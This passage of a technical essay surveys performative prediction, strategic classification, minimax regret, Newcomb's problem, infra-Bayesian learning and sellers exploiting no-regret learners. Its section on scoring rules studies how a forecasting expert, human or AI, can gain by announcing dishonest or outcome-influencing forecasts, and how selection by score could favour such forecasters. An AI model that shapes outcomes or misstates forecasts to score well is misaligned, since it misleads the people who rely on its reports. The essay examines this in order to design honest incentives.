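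These theorems explain why ordinary training methods tend not to produce runaway cycles, but a stable mixture, like a stable model, need not be optimal. The bus company would also cut its service to nothing if it adjusted gradually by gradient descent, an algorithm with sublinear external regret. Farina and Perdomo leave open when stable models are also optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes stability as a proxy for optimality that is easier to certify and can be reached by retraining.

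### Searching for the optimal model

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, measure regret against the optimal model, counting how people would have responded to it. Writing $\theta^*$ for that model, performative regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big[L(\theta_t,\theta_t)-L(\theta^*,\theta^*)\big].$$

Performative regret is the forecasting counterpart of Stackelberg regret, which lets the opponent best-respond to the alternative. A learner that converges to a stable but suboptimal model has linear performative regret. In the sellout example, the forecast of 0.6 has a performative regret of 0.04 per round.

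After using a model, the learner can usually see the resulting data and calculate how any other model would have performed on them. It remains uncertain only about how the data would have changed if it had used that other model. The learner could instead treat each model as a separate action and try many of them, but that would ignore this information.

Suppose the forecaster knows that changing its forecast shifts the true probability by at most half as much. It announces 0.6 and finds that the product sells out 60 percent of the time. If it had announced 0, the true probability would have been at least 0.3, and so would the loss. By the same reasoning, every forecast of 0.5 or less would have a loss of at least 0.25. The forecast of 0.6 has a loss of 0.24, so the forecaster can rule out all of those lower forecasts without trying them. A forecast of 1 could have a loss anywhere from 0.2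 to 0.6, so the forecaster has to test it.

Jagadeesan and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm whose performative regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most on the order of

$$\sqrt T+T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}(L_z\varepsilon)^{d/(d+2)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how strongly the data respond to the model, $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data, and $d$ measures how large a region of near-optimal models the learner must search. With $d=1$, the second term grows like $T^{2/3}$. With large $d$, regret remains close to linear for a very long time unless the response is weak. If people don't respond at all, the second term disappears. A standard algorithm that receives only its own losses would still have to search in that case, because its bound also depends on how quickly the loss changes with the model.

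Stronger assumptions about the response can lead to much lower regret. In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025), the leader sees some context in each round and learns which type of follower goes with it. The leader's regret against its best strategy is then at most a measure of the complexity of the possible rules linking contexts to follower types, however long the game lasts.

### Spam filters and the people they classify

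In strategic classification, people alter their data to get a better result from a published classifier. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, study a spam filter when senders can change their emails slightly. They prove that low external regret and low Stackelberg regret can be incompatible. Their example has two filters, called A and B here, with the following error rates.

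| Filter that senders respond to | Error rate of filter A | Error rate of filter B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.25 |

Filter A is better once senders have adapted to whichever filter is in use, with an error rate of 20 percent compared with 25 percent for B. But B would misclassify only 5 percent of the emails people send while A is in use, so an operator minimizing external regret switches to B. Senders then adapt, and the error rate rises to 25 percent. The operator now has no reason to switch back, because A would misclassify 90 percent of the emails people send under B. Most of these misclassified emails are legitimate messages that A would accept only after a small change, which their senders don't need to make while B is in use.

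If the operator uses A in a fraction $x$ of rounds, external regret per round is at least $0.15x$ and Stackelberg regret is $0.05(1-x)$, so they cannot both go to zero.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Grinder, minimizes Stackelberg regret by working out how some senders would have responded to other filters. If senders can move an email's features by at most $\delta$, then the email the filter received is within $\delta$ of the original, and the version sent to any other filter would be within $2\delta$ of the received email. A filter whose boundary is more than $2\delta$ from the received email would classify all those versions alike, so the operator knows whether that filter would have made an error. The operator remains uncertain only about filters with closer boundaries. The algorithm's regret grows roughly like $\sqrt T$, with logarithmic factors that depend on how finely it has to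 divide the space of filters.

### Paying forecasters to be honest

The operator of a spam filter wants the lowest error rate after senders respond, but someone who asks for a forecast may care more about its accuracy. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, ask how to reward an expert, human or artificial, for reporting what it believes will happen once the forecast is public. An honest forecast in this sense is a fixed point, meaning that the event has the announced probability after the announcement. In the sellout example, the only such forecast is 0.6.

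A proper scoring rule gives an expert the highest expected score for reporting its true beliefs, provided the report cannot affect the outcome. Squared loss is proper, but the expert in the sellout example would still announce 1. A rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best report when the outcome distribution is fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule, there are environments that respond only mildly to the forecast and have a single honest forecast, yet a different forecast has a higher expected score. If the response is a random smooth function of a fairly general kind, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it lies at the edge of the range, such as 0 or 1.

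They also measured the errors under a squared scoring rule in 948 randomly generated problems with five outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The problems were linear toy models, so the figure may not apply to real forecasts.

With two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the best report as close to honest as desired if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. The rule Oesterheld and colleagues use has very uneven stakes. For example, if the true probability moves half as much as the forecast, keeping the error below 0.01 makes the stakes near a forecast of 2/3 about 360 times as high as those near 1/2. They prove that stakes vary exponentially under every rule with such a guarantee. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the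 error arbitrarily close to zero. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), Chan had earlier proposed simple rules for two outcomes that discourage manipulation in a model with audits.

Minimizing external regret avoids the problem because each forecast is scored against the outcomes that followed, so a forecaster gains nothing by making them easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues measure regret against an expert that knows the probability of each outcome but not the outcome itself. They prove that, under mild continuity conditions, a forecaster has sublinear external regret exactly when its average error goes to zero. In the sellout example, such a forecaster moves toward 0.6, even though it could have had a lower loss elsewhere.

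By contrast, a learner that tries forecasts at random and records an average score for each will settle on 1. Learning a separate value for each action leads to the best policy here, unlike in Newcomb's problem, because people respond to the announced forecast rather than the probability with which the learner chose it. A developer that trains many forecasters to minimize external regret and keeps those with the best total scores could also bring back the incentive by accident, because this selects for any that have learned to influence outcomes.

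Boeken and colleagues study forecasts that are conditional on what people do in response. In the outbreak example, no single probability is correct, but it is correct to forecast an outbreak if officials do nothing and none if they act. Conditional forecasts do not remove the incentive to mislead. Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.5 under plan A and 0.25 under plan B, and a manager picks the plan with the higher forecast. If an expert reports both probabilities honestly, the manager picks plan A and the expert's expected squared loss is 0.25. If the expert instead reports 0.2 for plan A and the true probability for plan B, the manager picks plan B and the expert's expected loss falls to about 0.19. Nobody finds out that the forecast for plan A was false, because plan A is never tried.

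One remedy is to pay the expert according to how well the project turns out. Another is to charge only for the error in the forecast and not for the unpredictability of the outcome. If an event happens in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent cases that follow the same forecast $\theta$, an unbiased estimate of the squared error is

$$(\hat p-\theta)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

In the sellout example, its expected value is 0 for a forecast of 0.6 and 0.04 for a forecast of 1, so the forecaster does best by giving the honest forecast, 0.6. This method needs at least two cases for each forecast, so it can't be used for one-off events. It also doesn't check the claim about plan A if the manager never picks that plan.

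There may also be several accurate forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers respond to the prediction, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would all prove accurate. Under squared loss, an expert limited to these three would choose 10 or 90 percent, because they make the outcome more predictable. If the expert is penalized only for the difference between its forecast and the resulting probability, all three carry zero penalty, so it has no reason to prefer the 10 percent forecast, which would probably save the bank.

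## Choosing without knowing how the environment responds

The forecaster in the sellout example could pick the best forecast because it knew how buyers would react. An agent often has to act before it knows whether the environment responds to it. It can assign probabilities to the possible response functions, or it can follow a rule that protects it against the worst of them.

### Newcomb's problem with a doubtful predictor

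Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with the usual sums and one-boxes with probability $p$. It thinks there are three possible response functions. In the first, a predictor has read its policy and filled the closed box with probability $p$. In the other two there is no predictor, and the closed box is always full in one and always empty in the other. The amounts below are in dollars.

| Response function | Expected payoff | Best possible payoff | Policy regret |
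|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | $1000+999000p$ | 1,000,000 | $999000(1-p)$ |
| Always full | $1001000-1000p$ | 1,001,000 | $1000p$ |
| Always empty | $1000-1000p$ | 1,000 | $1000p$ |

An expected-utility maximizer needs a prior probability $q$ that the predictor exists. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing gains 999,000 dollars if the predictor exists and loses 1,000 dollars if it does not. One-boxing is therefore better when $999000q$ exceeds $1000(1-q)$, that is, when $q$ is above 0.001. How the agent divides the remaining probability between a full and an empty box does not affect this threshold.

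Minimax policy regret needs no prior. Raising the probability $p$ of one-boxing lowers the regret under the predictor and raises it under the other two response functions, so the largest regret is smallest when the regrets are equal, at $999000(1-p)=1000p$. The agent therefore one-boxes with probability 0.999, and its regret is 999 dollars under all three response functions.

Under maximin utility, only the case where the box is always empty matters, because every policy has its lowest expected payoff there. Any probability of one-boxing lowers that payoff below 1,000 dollars, so the agent always two-boxes.

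| Rule | Probability of one-boxing | Payoff with predictor | Payoff if always full | Payoff if always empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, $q$ above 0.001 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Minimax policy regret | 0.999 | 999,001 | 1,000,001 | 1 |
| Maximin utility | 0 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

### Priors, menus and lists of scenarios

The expected-utility verdict looks robust because the prize is so large that one-boxing is better unless the chance of a predictor is below one in a thousand, and few people would put it that low. If the closed box could hold at most 2,000 dollars, the threshold would be one half, and two people with nearly the same opinion could act in opposite ways. Neither would expect to lose much by choosing wrongly. At a probability of 0.49, for example, one-boxing is worse by only 20 dollars on average. This is little help to someone who has no idea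 what the probability is.

Minimax regret doesn't entirely avoid the need for a prior. At $q=0.001$, expected regret is 999 dollars for every value of $p$, so an expected-utility maximizer with that prior would be willing to copy the minimax-regret agent. With a prize of 2,000 dollars, the corresponding prior is one half. The minimax-regret agent therefore acts as if the probability of a predictor depended on the amounts in the boxes, even though those amounts are not evidence about predictors.

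The one-boxing probability that minimizes the largest regret also depends on which options are available, as it did when the cook could take a side bet. Suppose someone offers the agent a contract in place of the boxes. It pays $500,000 if the closed box is always empty and costs the agent a billion dollars otherwise. The agent will not sign, but the offer raises the best possible payoff with an always-empty box from $1,000 to $500,000. This adds $499,000 to the regret of both one-boxing and two-boxing in that case. Two-boxing more often reduces that regret slightly. The largest regret is now minimized at a one-boxing probability of one half, down from 0.999, where it is $499,500.

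A maximin-utility agent ignores the contract, and so does an expected-utility maximizer unless it is almost certain that the box is always empty. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a case in which removing an option breaks a regret minimizer's tie between two others. It notes that this cannot happen under maximin, where adding or removing options leaves the order of the rest unchanged. This is a practical problem for public planners. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* warns that firms competing for a contract can game a process based on minimax regret, for instance by submitting a project they expect to lose because it makes a rival's project look worse. One partial safeguard is that a new option cannot affect the choice among the old ones if, in every scenario, some old option is at least as good.

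Maximin can be too cautious. In the Newcomb example, it gives up $999,000 in one case to save $1,000 in another. It also depends heavily on which scenarios are included. If the agent rules out the always-empty box, the worst payoff from one-boxing becomes $1,000,000, and maximin switches from never one-boxing to always one-boxing. Minimax regret still one-boxes with probability 0.999, because the always-full box produces the same regrets as the always-empty one.

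*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* compares minimizing the largest cost with minimizing the largest regret (minimax regret) on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios, and costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the first rule and 0.329 under the second. Minimizing expected cost would give 0.325, so minimax regret came close to the best possible average without using the probabilities.

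Minimax regret compares policies only by their largest regret, so it doesn't favor one that also has less regret elsewhere. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can stall an agent's training. A second program picks the training mazes, choosing those where the agent has the most regret. In some mazes the goal is invisible and the agent must guess between two ends, for a reward of 1 or −1, so its average regret is 1 however much it trains. In ordinary mazes the regret is at most 0.9. The program therefore keeps picking the guessing mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the others. Beukman and colleagues propose keeping the agent's behavior in the guessing mazes and applying minimax regret again to the rest. In their tests, this beat the standard method where unavoidable regret was high.

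### When evidence arrives

Both worst-case rules can also make an agent abandon its own plan. In an example from Beukman and colleagues, an agent is in world A or world B, receives a signal that is right 99 percent of the time, and then has to bet $100 on which world it is in. If it plans to follow the signal, it wins $98 on average in either world and its regret is $2, so following the signal is the minimax-regret plan.

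Now suppose the signal for A arrives and the agent applies the rule afresh. Both worlds are still possible, and the rule doesn't use their probabilities, so the agent flips a coin. If it does this after either signal, its regret is $100. Maximin utility leads to the same reversal, which lowers the agent's guaranteed average from $98 to zero. Before the signal, the agent could count on it being correct in most cases, whichever world it was in, but afterwards the agent gives the case in which the signal is wrong as much weight as the case in which it is right.

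*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives axioms for a version of minimax regret that avoids this conflict. The axioms require an agent's choices after different observations to fit together into one plan, and they require only a weak form of independence from unchosen options.

Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, instead let evidence change how much each hypothesis counts. The agent has a set of probability distributions, and each distribution $P$ has a weight $\alpha_P$ between 0 and 1, with the largest weight equal to 1. The agent picks the act $a$ that minimizes

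$$\max_P\ \alpha_P\,\mathbb E_P[R(a,s)].$$

With a single distribution, this rule is the same as maximizing expected utility. If the set contains every distribution and all the weights are 1, it is ordinary minimax regret. After an observation, the agent updates each distribution in the usual way. It also multiplies each distribution's weight by the probability that distribution gave to the observation, and rescales the weights so that the largest is again 1.

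In the betting example, after the signal for A, world A has weight 1 and world B has weight 1/99. The agent then bets on A with probability 0.99, which is close to its original plan.

In Halpern and Leung's example, a robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs. Depending on the height of the stairs, the fall breaks either one cupcake, which the client will accept, or ten, which the client will not.

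| Act | Utility, 1 broken | Utility, 10 broken | Regret, 1 broken | Regret, 10 broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Check the box | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

With equal weights, the robot checks. Now suppose a passer-by truthfully reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The chance of this is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight of the ten-broken hypothesis falls to about 0.39. The largest weighted regret of continuing is now about 3,900, compared with 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues if it has to pick one act outright. A robot that updated its distributions but had no weights would still check, even after hearing that the first 990 cupcakes were intact, because all ten of the others could be broken.

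As evidence accumulates, one distribution usually gets most of the weight, and the rule approaches expected-utility maximization. Halpern and Leung stress that this works only if the source of the evidence is stable. An opponent with a fixed response function is stable even if its moves vary, but one that changes how it responds can make the weights misleading. The rule still depends on the menu of available options.

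### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent can learn how its environment responds only if it can recover from the actions it takes while learning. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a pair of environments from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one environment, action α leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, and action β leads to "heaven", where it is 1 forever. The other environment swaps the two actions.

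If the agent takes α with probability $x$, its regret over $m$ rounds is $xm$ in one environment and $(1-x)m$ in the other. At least one of these is $m/2$ or more, so every policy has linear regret in at least one of the two environments. No learning algorithm can do better, because the agent gets no evidence until it is too late to use it.

Expected utility still ranks the policies. If the agent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that β leads to heaven, then β has an expected utility of $0.9m$ and α has $0.1m$. The agent may be wrong, in which case it will have the maximum regret, but it has a reason for its choice. Minimizing maximum regret here means flipping a coin, whatever the evidence about the two actions. No algorithm achieves sublinear regret in this case, so that standard for learning algorithms gives no guidance.

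Guarantees of sublinear regret therefore need an assumption that rules out such traps. Leike calls an environment recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi\Big|\mathbb E^{\pi^*}[V^*_t]-\mathbb E^{\pi}[V^*_t]\Big|\to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

Here $V^*_t$ is the highest value the agent can still obtain from round $t$ onward, measured as a weighted average of future rewards, and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. The formula compares an agent that has always acted optimally with one that followed some other policy $\pi$ up to round $t$. If both act optimally from then on, the difference between the values they can still obtain must eventually vanish, however bad $\pi$ was. In Hutter's example, the difference stays at 1.

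Recoverability depends on the agent's patience as well as on the environment. If a mistake takes 1,000 rounds to repair, an agent that looks 2,000 rounds ahead loses half of what it cares about, while one that looks a million rounds ahead loses a thousandth. If the agent's horizon keeps growing, any environment with finitely many states is recoverable as long as the agent can always get from each state to every other. The opponents with short memories that made the block method work also allow recovery. An opponent that never forgives a defection is a trap, because nothing the agent does later can restore cooperation.

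Leike proves that an agent has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment if its expected value approaches the optimum and its horizon grows more slowly than time. Thompson sampling meets the condition on expected value. A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again.

Maximizing expected utility does not always lead to low regret, even when there are no traps. Leike constructs "dogmatic" priors, under which any departure from some favored policy probably leads to hell. The agent never experiments, so it never finds out that it is wrong. For example, an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly could get stuck with a policy that is right a third of the time, even though random guessing would be right half the time.

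Experimenting can lose an agent more reward than it gains. Suppose there are 101 levers. The first gives a reward of 0.999 per pull, an unknown one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 pulls, an agent that stays with the first lever has a regret of 0.1, while Thompson sampling spends about 50 mostly unrewarded pulls looking for the better lever. An expected-utility maximizer would stay with the first lever. The regret of this policy grows linearly with the number of pulls, but over 100 pulls it is far smaller than that of Thompson sampling.

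### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose environment is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. An environment that contains a predictor of the agent is one example, because two systems cannot in general both contain a complete model of each other. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the theory with Alex Appel, explained it in an interview on the podcast AXRP.

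An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it can describe part of the world while leaving the rest open. Suppose every second bit in a long string is 0 and the others follow no pattern the agent could compute. The agent can use the set of all distributions in which every second bit is 0, without making any claim about the other bits.

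The agent judges a policy by its worst expected utility within each set, and then averages over the sets using a prior $w$. If $U(\pi,\mu)$ is the expected utility of policy $\pi$ under distribution $\mu$, the agent maximizes

$$\sum_h w(h)\min_{\mu\in h}U(\pi,\mu).$$

This rule reduces to ordinary expected-utility maximization when every set contains one distribution, and to maximin when there is only one set. The agent's caution therefore depends on how it groups the possibilities. In the Newcomb example, the agent two-boxes if it puts all three response functions into one set. If the predictor is one hypothesis and "always full or always empty" is another, the agent one-boxes whenever the predictor's weight is above 0.001, as an expected-utility maximizer would.

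Regret has a different job in this theory. The agent doesn't minimize it when choosing, but it is the test of whether the agent has learned. The regret of policy $\pi$ under hypothesis $h$ is

$$\max_{\pi'}\min_{\mu\in h}U(\pi',\mu)-\min_{\mu\in h}U(\pi,\mu).$$

The agent learns a class of hypotheses if this gap, averaged over time, goes to zero for every hypothesis in the class as the agent becomes more patient. The benchmark is the best result any policy could guarantee, which is often much lower than the best result in hindsight.

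An experiment by Aryal and colleagues shows how the infra-Bayesian measure of regret differs from the ordinary one. One arm of a gambling machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets both probabilities in every round. The second arm guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4, so always pulling it has no regret by the infra-Bayesian measure. By the ordinary measure, its regret could reach 0.3 per round. A minimax-regret agent would pull the first arm 3/8 of the time, which limits its ordinary regret to about 0.19 per round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, and would keep doing so however often the first paid better. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, since a hostile mechanism could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payoff.

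One argument for basing the choice rule on guaranteed utility rather than regret is that minimax-regret rules combine badly with learning. The closest learning version is the adversarial bandit, in which an algorithm such as Exp3 does nearly as well as the best fixed action on any sequence of payoffs. This method becomes intractable when actions also change the state and an opponent can alter the rules arbitrarily between episodes. Even in the simple case, it minimizes external regret, which accurately measures what the agent lost by not playing the best fixed action only if the opponent is oblivious, meaning that it doesn't react to the agent's actions.

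Policy regret does not assume an oblivious opponent. The difficulty of learning affects both kinds of regret and infra-Bayesian learning, which also needs hypotheses that the agent can learn. Kosoy notes that learning theory usually assumes there are no irreversible mistakes. But infra-Bayesian learning aims only for a guarantee, which is easier to achieve than matching the best policy in hindsight.

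Infra-Bayesian agents also keep to their plans when evidence arrives. When an observation rules out a branch of events, the agent keeps a record of what its policy would have earned there. In the betting example, suppose the signal for A has arrived. If the agent now bets on A, its average over both signals is still $98 in each world. If it flips a coin instead, its average in world A is −$1, because it gains nothing on average after the usual signal and loses $100 after the rare one. The worst case is therefore better if it follows the signal, as it planned. The same kind of record lets it pay in counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed heads.

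### Treating a wrong prediction as impossible

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses describe what follows from actions and observations, so they cannot directly represent a predictor's knowledge of the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel leave the prediction open and treat any mistaken prediction as a contradiction. An impossible event corresponds to an empty set of distributions. The minimum over an empty set is infinite, so a contradiction counts as infinitely good and can never be the worst case.

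| Policy | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Contradiction | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. It assumes only that the prediction will be correct, not that its choice influences the contents.

Whoever writes the hypothesis decides which events are impossible, so this can look like assuming the answer. In its defense, an agent could learn the hypothesis from experience. An agent that repeatedly faces an accurate predictor never sees a false prediction, so nothing it observes counts against the hypothesis. The same method also works for other problems without a new rule for each. For example, it leads the agent to refuse to pay in XOR blackmail.

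But it works only if a false prediction would be detected. This condition is called pseudocausality. A problem is pseudocausal if every suboptimal policy differs from every optimal one in at least one situation that has nonzero probability under the suboptimal policy. Less formally, Kosoy requires that what happens to the agent not depend on what it would do in a situation that has no chance of arising.

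The optimality theorem applies to finite problems that the agent faces repeatedly. If the problem is pseudocausal, the best worst-case value in the encoded problem approaches the value of the best policy in the original as the agent becomes more patient. Policies that are optimal for the encoded problem in this limit are also optimal for the original. An infra-Bayesian agent whose prior includes the encoded hypothesis will therefore come to achieve the same value as an agent that maximizes policy-level expected utility.

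Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes fails the condition. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. If it wrongly predicts that the agent would take both, it leaves the second box empty. The agent then never sees the million, so nothing the agent does can show that the prediction was wrong.

| Policy | Result with a correct predictor | Worst case in the encoded problem |
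|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever it sees | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| One-box only if it sees the million | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box only if it sees the million | $0 | $0 |
| Two-box whatever it sees | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The second and fourth policies have the same worst case, although one earns a thousand times as much. They differ only when the second box is full, which never happens to an agent that always two-boxes. An infra-Bayesian agent has no reason to prefer the better policy, and it will learn to expect an empty box.

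Reversing the condition removes the difficulty. Suppose the predictor leaves the second box empty only if it forecasts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. An agent that would take only the second box if it saw it was empty can never see it empty, because that choice would prove the forecast wrong. The agent therefore finds the box full, takes both, and gets $1,001,000.

A little noise also helps. Suppose the second box is full at random in at least 1 percent of rounds, even if the predictor expects two-boxing. An agent that one-boxes on seeing the million then has at least a 1 percent chance per round of exposing a false forecast. The chance that a false forecast goes undetected is at most 37 percent after 100 rounds and less than 1 percent after 500. Over enough rounds, one-boxing on a full box has the better worst case. The agent can create the noise itself by sometimes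 acting at random. Kosoy told AXRP that this works but seemed "a little hacky".

Kosoy suggests that pseudocausality may simply be the condition that makes a problem fair. One argument for this is that a learning agent should drop a hypothesis when it observes something the hypothesis ruled out, and it can't do that while also following the policy that is optimal under the hypothesis for that observation. This won't persuade someone who thinks an agent should one-box even when it can see the million, because agents that do so are the ones that usually get the million.

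### Small tests

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. The learner switched to one-boxing at a predictor accuracy of 0.55. Because the payoffs and the accuracy were already known, any agent maximizing policy-level expected utility would have done the same, so the result did not test the learner's caution.

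The trap bandit tests the worst-case part of the theory, although its environment does not respond to the agent's policy. One of its two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world can be safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better, but guarded against the worst case on whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had a prior for both. Of the Bayesian agents, the table shows those that always pulled the arm with the highest expected reward.

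| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling with the wrong prior had a catastrophe rate of 64.5 percent, hardly safer than the Bayesian with the wrong prior.

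The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. In a risky world, catastrophes would then reduce that arm's payoff by an average of 10 per pull. Without them, the trapped arm pays 0.4 more than the other, so a Bayesian agent should avoid it if the agent thinks the chance of a risky world is above 4 percent. The agent that did so badly had a prior of 1 percent when the true chance was 99 percent. A prior of 5 percent, though still very far from the truth, would have led it to avoid the trapped arm.

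When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret. Its median regret was 39.6, which means it pulled the lower-paying arm about 99 times in 100. With a 1 percent chance of a risky world, always pulling the better-paying arm has an average regret of about 9.6, including the catastrophes, compared with about 39.6 for always pulling the other arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and also that their bounds on the agent's regret still grow linearly with time.

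## Opponents and predictors that know the decision procedure

Search engine advertisers can bid through a program that learns from past auctions. A seller who knows how the program learns can set prices based on how it will respond. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) analyzes how much such a seller can earn when the buyer is a no-regret learner, meaning one with sublinear external regret. Earlier research had found that the behavior of most bidders on Bing was consistent with this kind of learning.

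### Overcharging a learner

In one example, a seller offers a buyer one item per round. The buyer's value for the item varies between rounds and is 1/4 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The best fixed prices are 1/4, 1/2 and 1, each of which earns the seller an average of 1/4 per round.

Suppose instead that the seller lets the buyer bid 0 or 1. A bid of 1 always wins the item, which is free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second half. The buyer is "mean-based", meaning it nearly always takes the action with the highest total payoff so far. It keeps separate totals for each of its three values. Multiplicative weights and Exp3 are both mean-based.

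| Buyer's value | Gain from each purchase, first half | Gain from each purchase, second half | When the buyer stops buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | −3/4 | Two thirds of the way through |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | At the end |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | At the end |

In a game of $T$ rounds, the seller earns 1 in every round between $T/2$ and $2T/3$. In the last third, the buyer still buys in half the rounds. The seller therefore earns $T/6+T/6=T/3$ in total, compared with $T/4$ from the best fixed price.

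When its value is 1/2, the buyer loses in the second half of the game everything it gained in the first half. It still has no external regret, because the only fixed alternatives are to always bid 0 or always bid 1, and both give a total of zero. The buyer would have done better by stopping halfway, but external regret does not compare it with a plan that switches bids partway through.

The seller can earn nearly the buyer's whole average value, 1/2 per round, by offering more bids. A single auction design achieves this for every distribution of values by luring the buyer into bidding above its value. If the buyer never does so, the seller can still earn at least 7/24 per round in this example, which is more than 1/4.

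A buyer whose value is 1/2 would have done better to behave as it does when its value is 1/4, because it stops buying sooner at the lower value. Braverman and colleagues also construct an algorithm that fixes this by having no regret relative to acting as if its value were lower. A buyer using this algorithm has no reason to misstate its value, so its payments satisfy the same constraints as in an auction where truthful bidding is optimal. The seller then can't earn more than it would from the best fixed price.

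### What low swap regret prevents

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the question to any game between a learner and an "optimizer" who knows how the learner learns. The paper compares the optimizer's payoff with its Stackelberg value, which is the most it could get by announcing a fixed mixture of actions and letting the learner best-respond. If none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner by repeating a suitable mixture. The optimizer can sometimes get much more than its Stackelberg value.

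The following game is from the same paper, with a small payoff set to 0.01. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second.

| Optimizer's action | Learner: Left | Learner: Middle | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the optimizer commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. If it commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, none of the learner's actions gives the optimizer more than 0 on average. The optimizer's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

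Against a mean-based learner, the optimizer can instead play Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. The table shows what each of the learner's actions would have earned in total.

| Rounds played | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5T$ | $0.005T$ | $-0.5T$ | 0 |
| $0.505T$ | 0 | $-0.495T$ | 0 |
| $T$ | $-0.495T$ | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left until Left's lead runs out, and then plays Right for the rest of the game, because Middle takes the whole second half to make up for its early losses. The optimizer earns 2 in each of the last $0.495T$ rounds, or 0.99 per round overall. The learner ends with a total of 0, the same as the best fixed action, so it has no external regret. But Middle would have earned the learner 1 in every round where it played Right, so its swap regret, which allows a separate replacement for each action, is 0.495 per round.

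Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an optimizer cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value per round against a learner with sublinear swap regret. We can group the rounds by the learner's action. In each group that makes up a sizable share of the game, the action must be close to a best response to the optimizer's average play in those rounds, or the learner's swap regret would grow linearly. So the optimizer gets no more from any such group than it could get by announcing that average as a fixed mixture.

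The same limit holds for every no-regret learner with only two actions, because such a learner also has no swap regret. In larger games, any no-regret algorithm that optimizers cannot manipulate must also have sublinear swap regret, according to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025). Sublinear swap regret can take a long time to provide effective protection, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026). Games with private information or several stages require stronger conditions.

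### Goalkeepers and kickers

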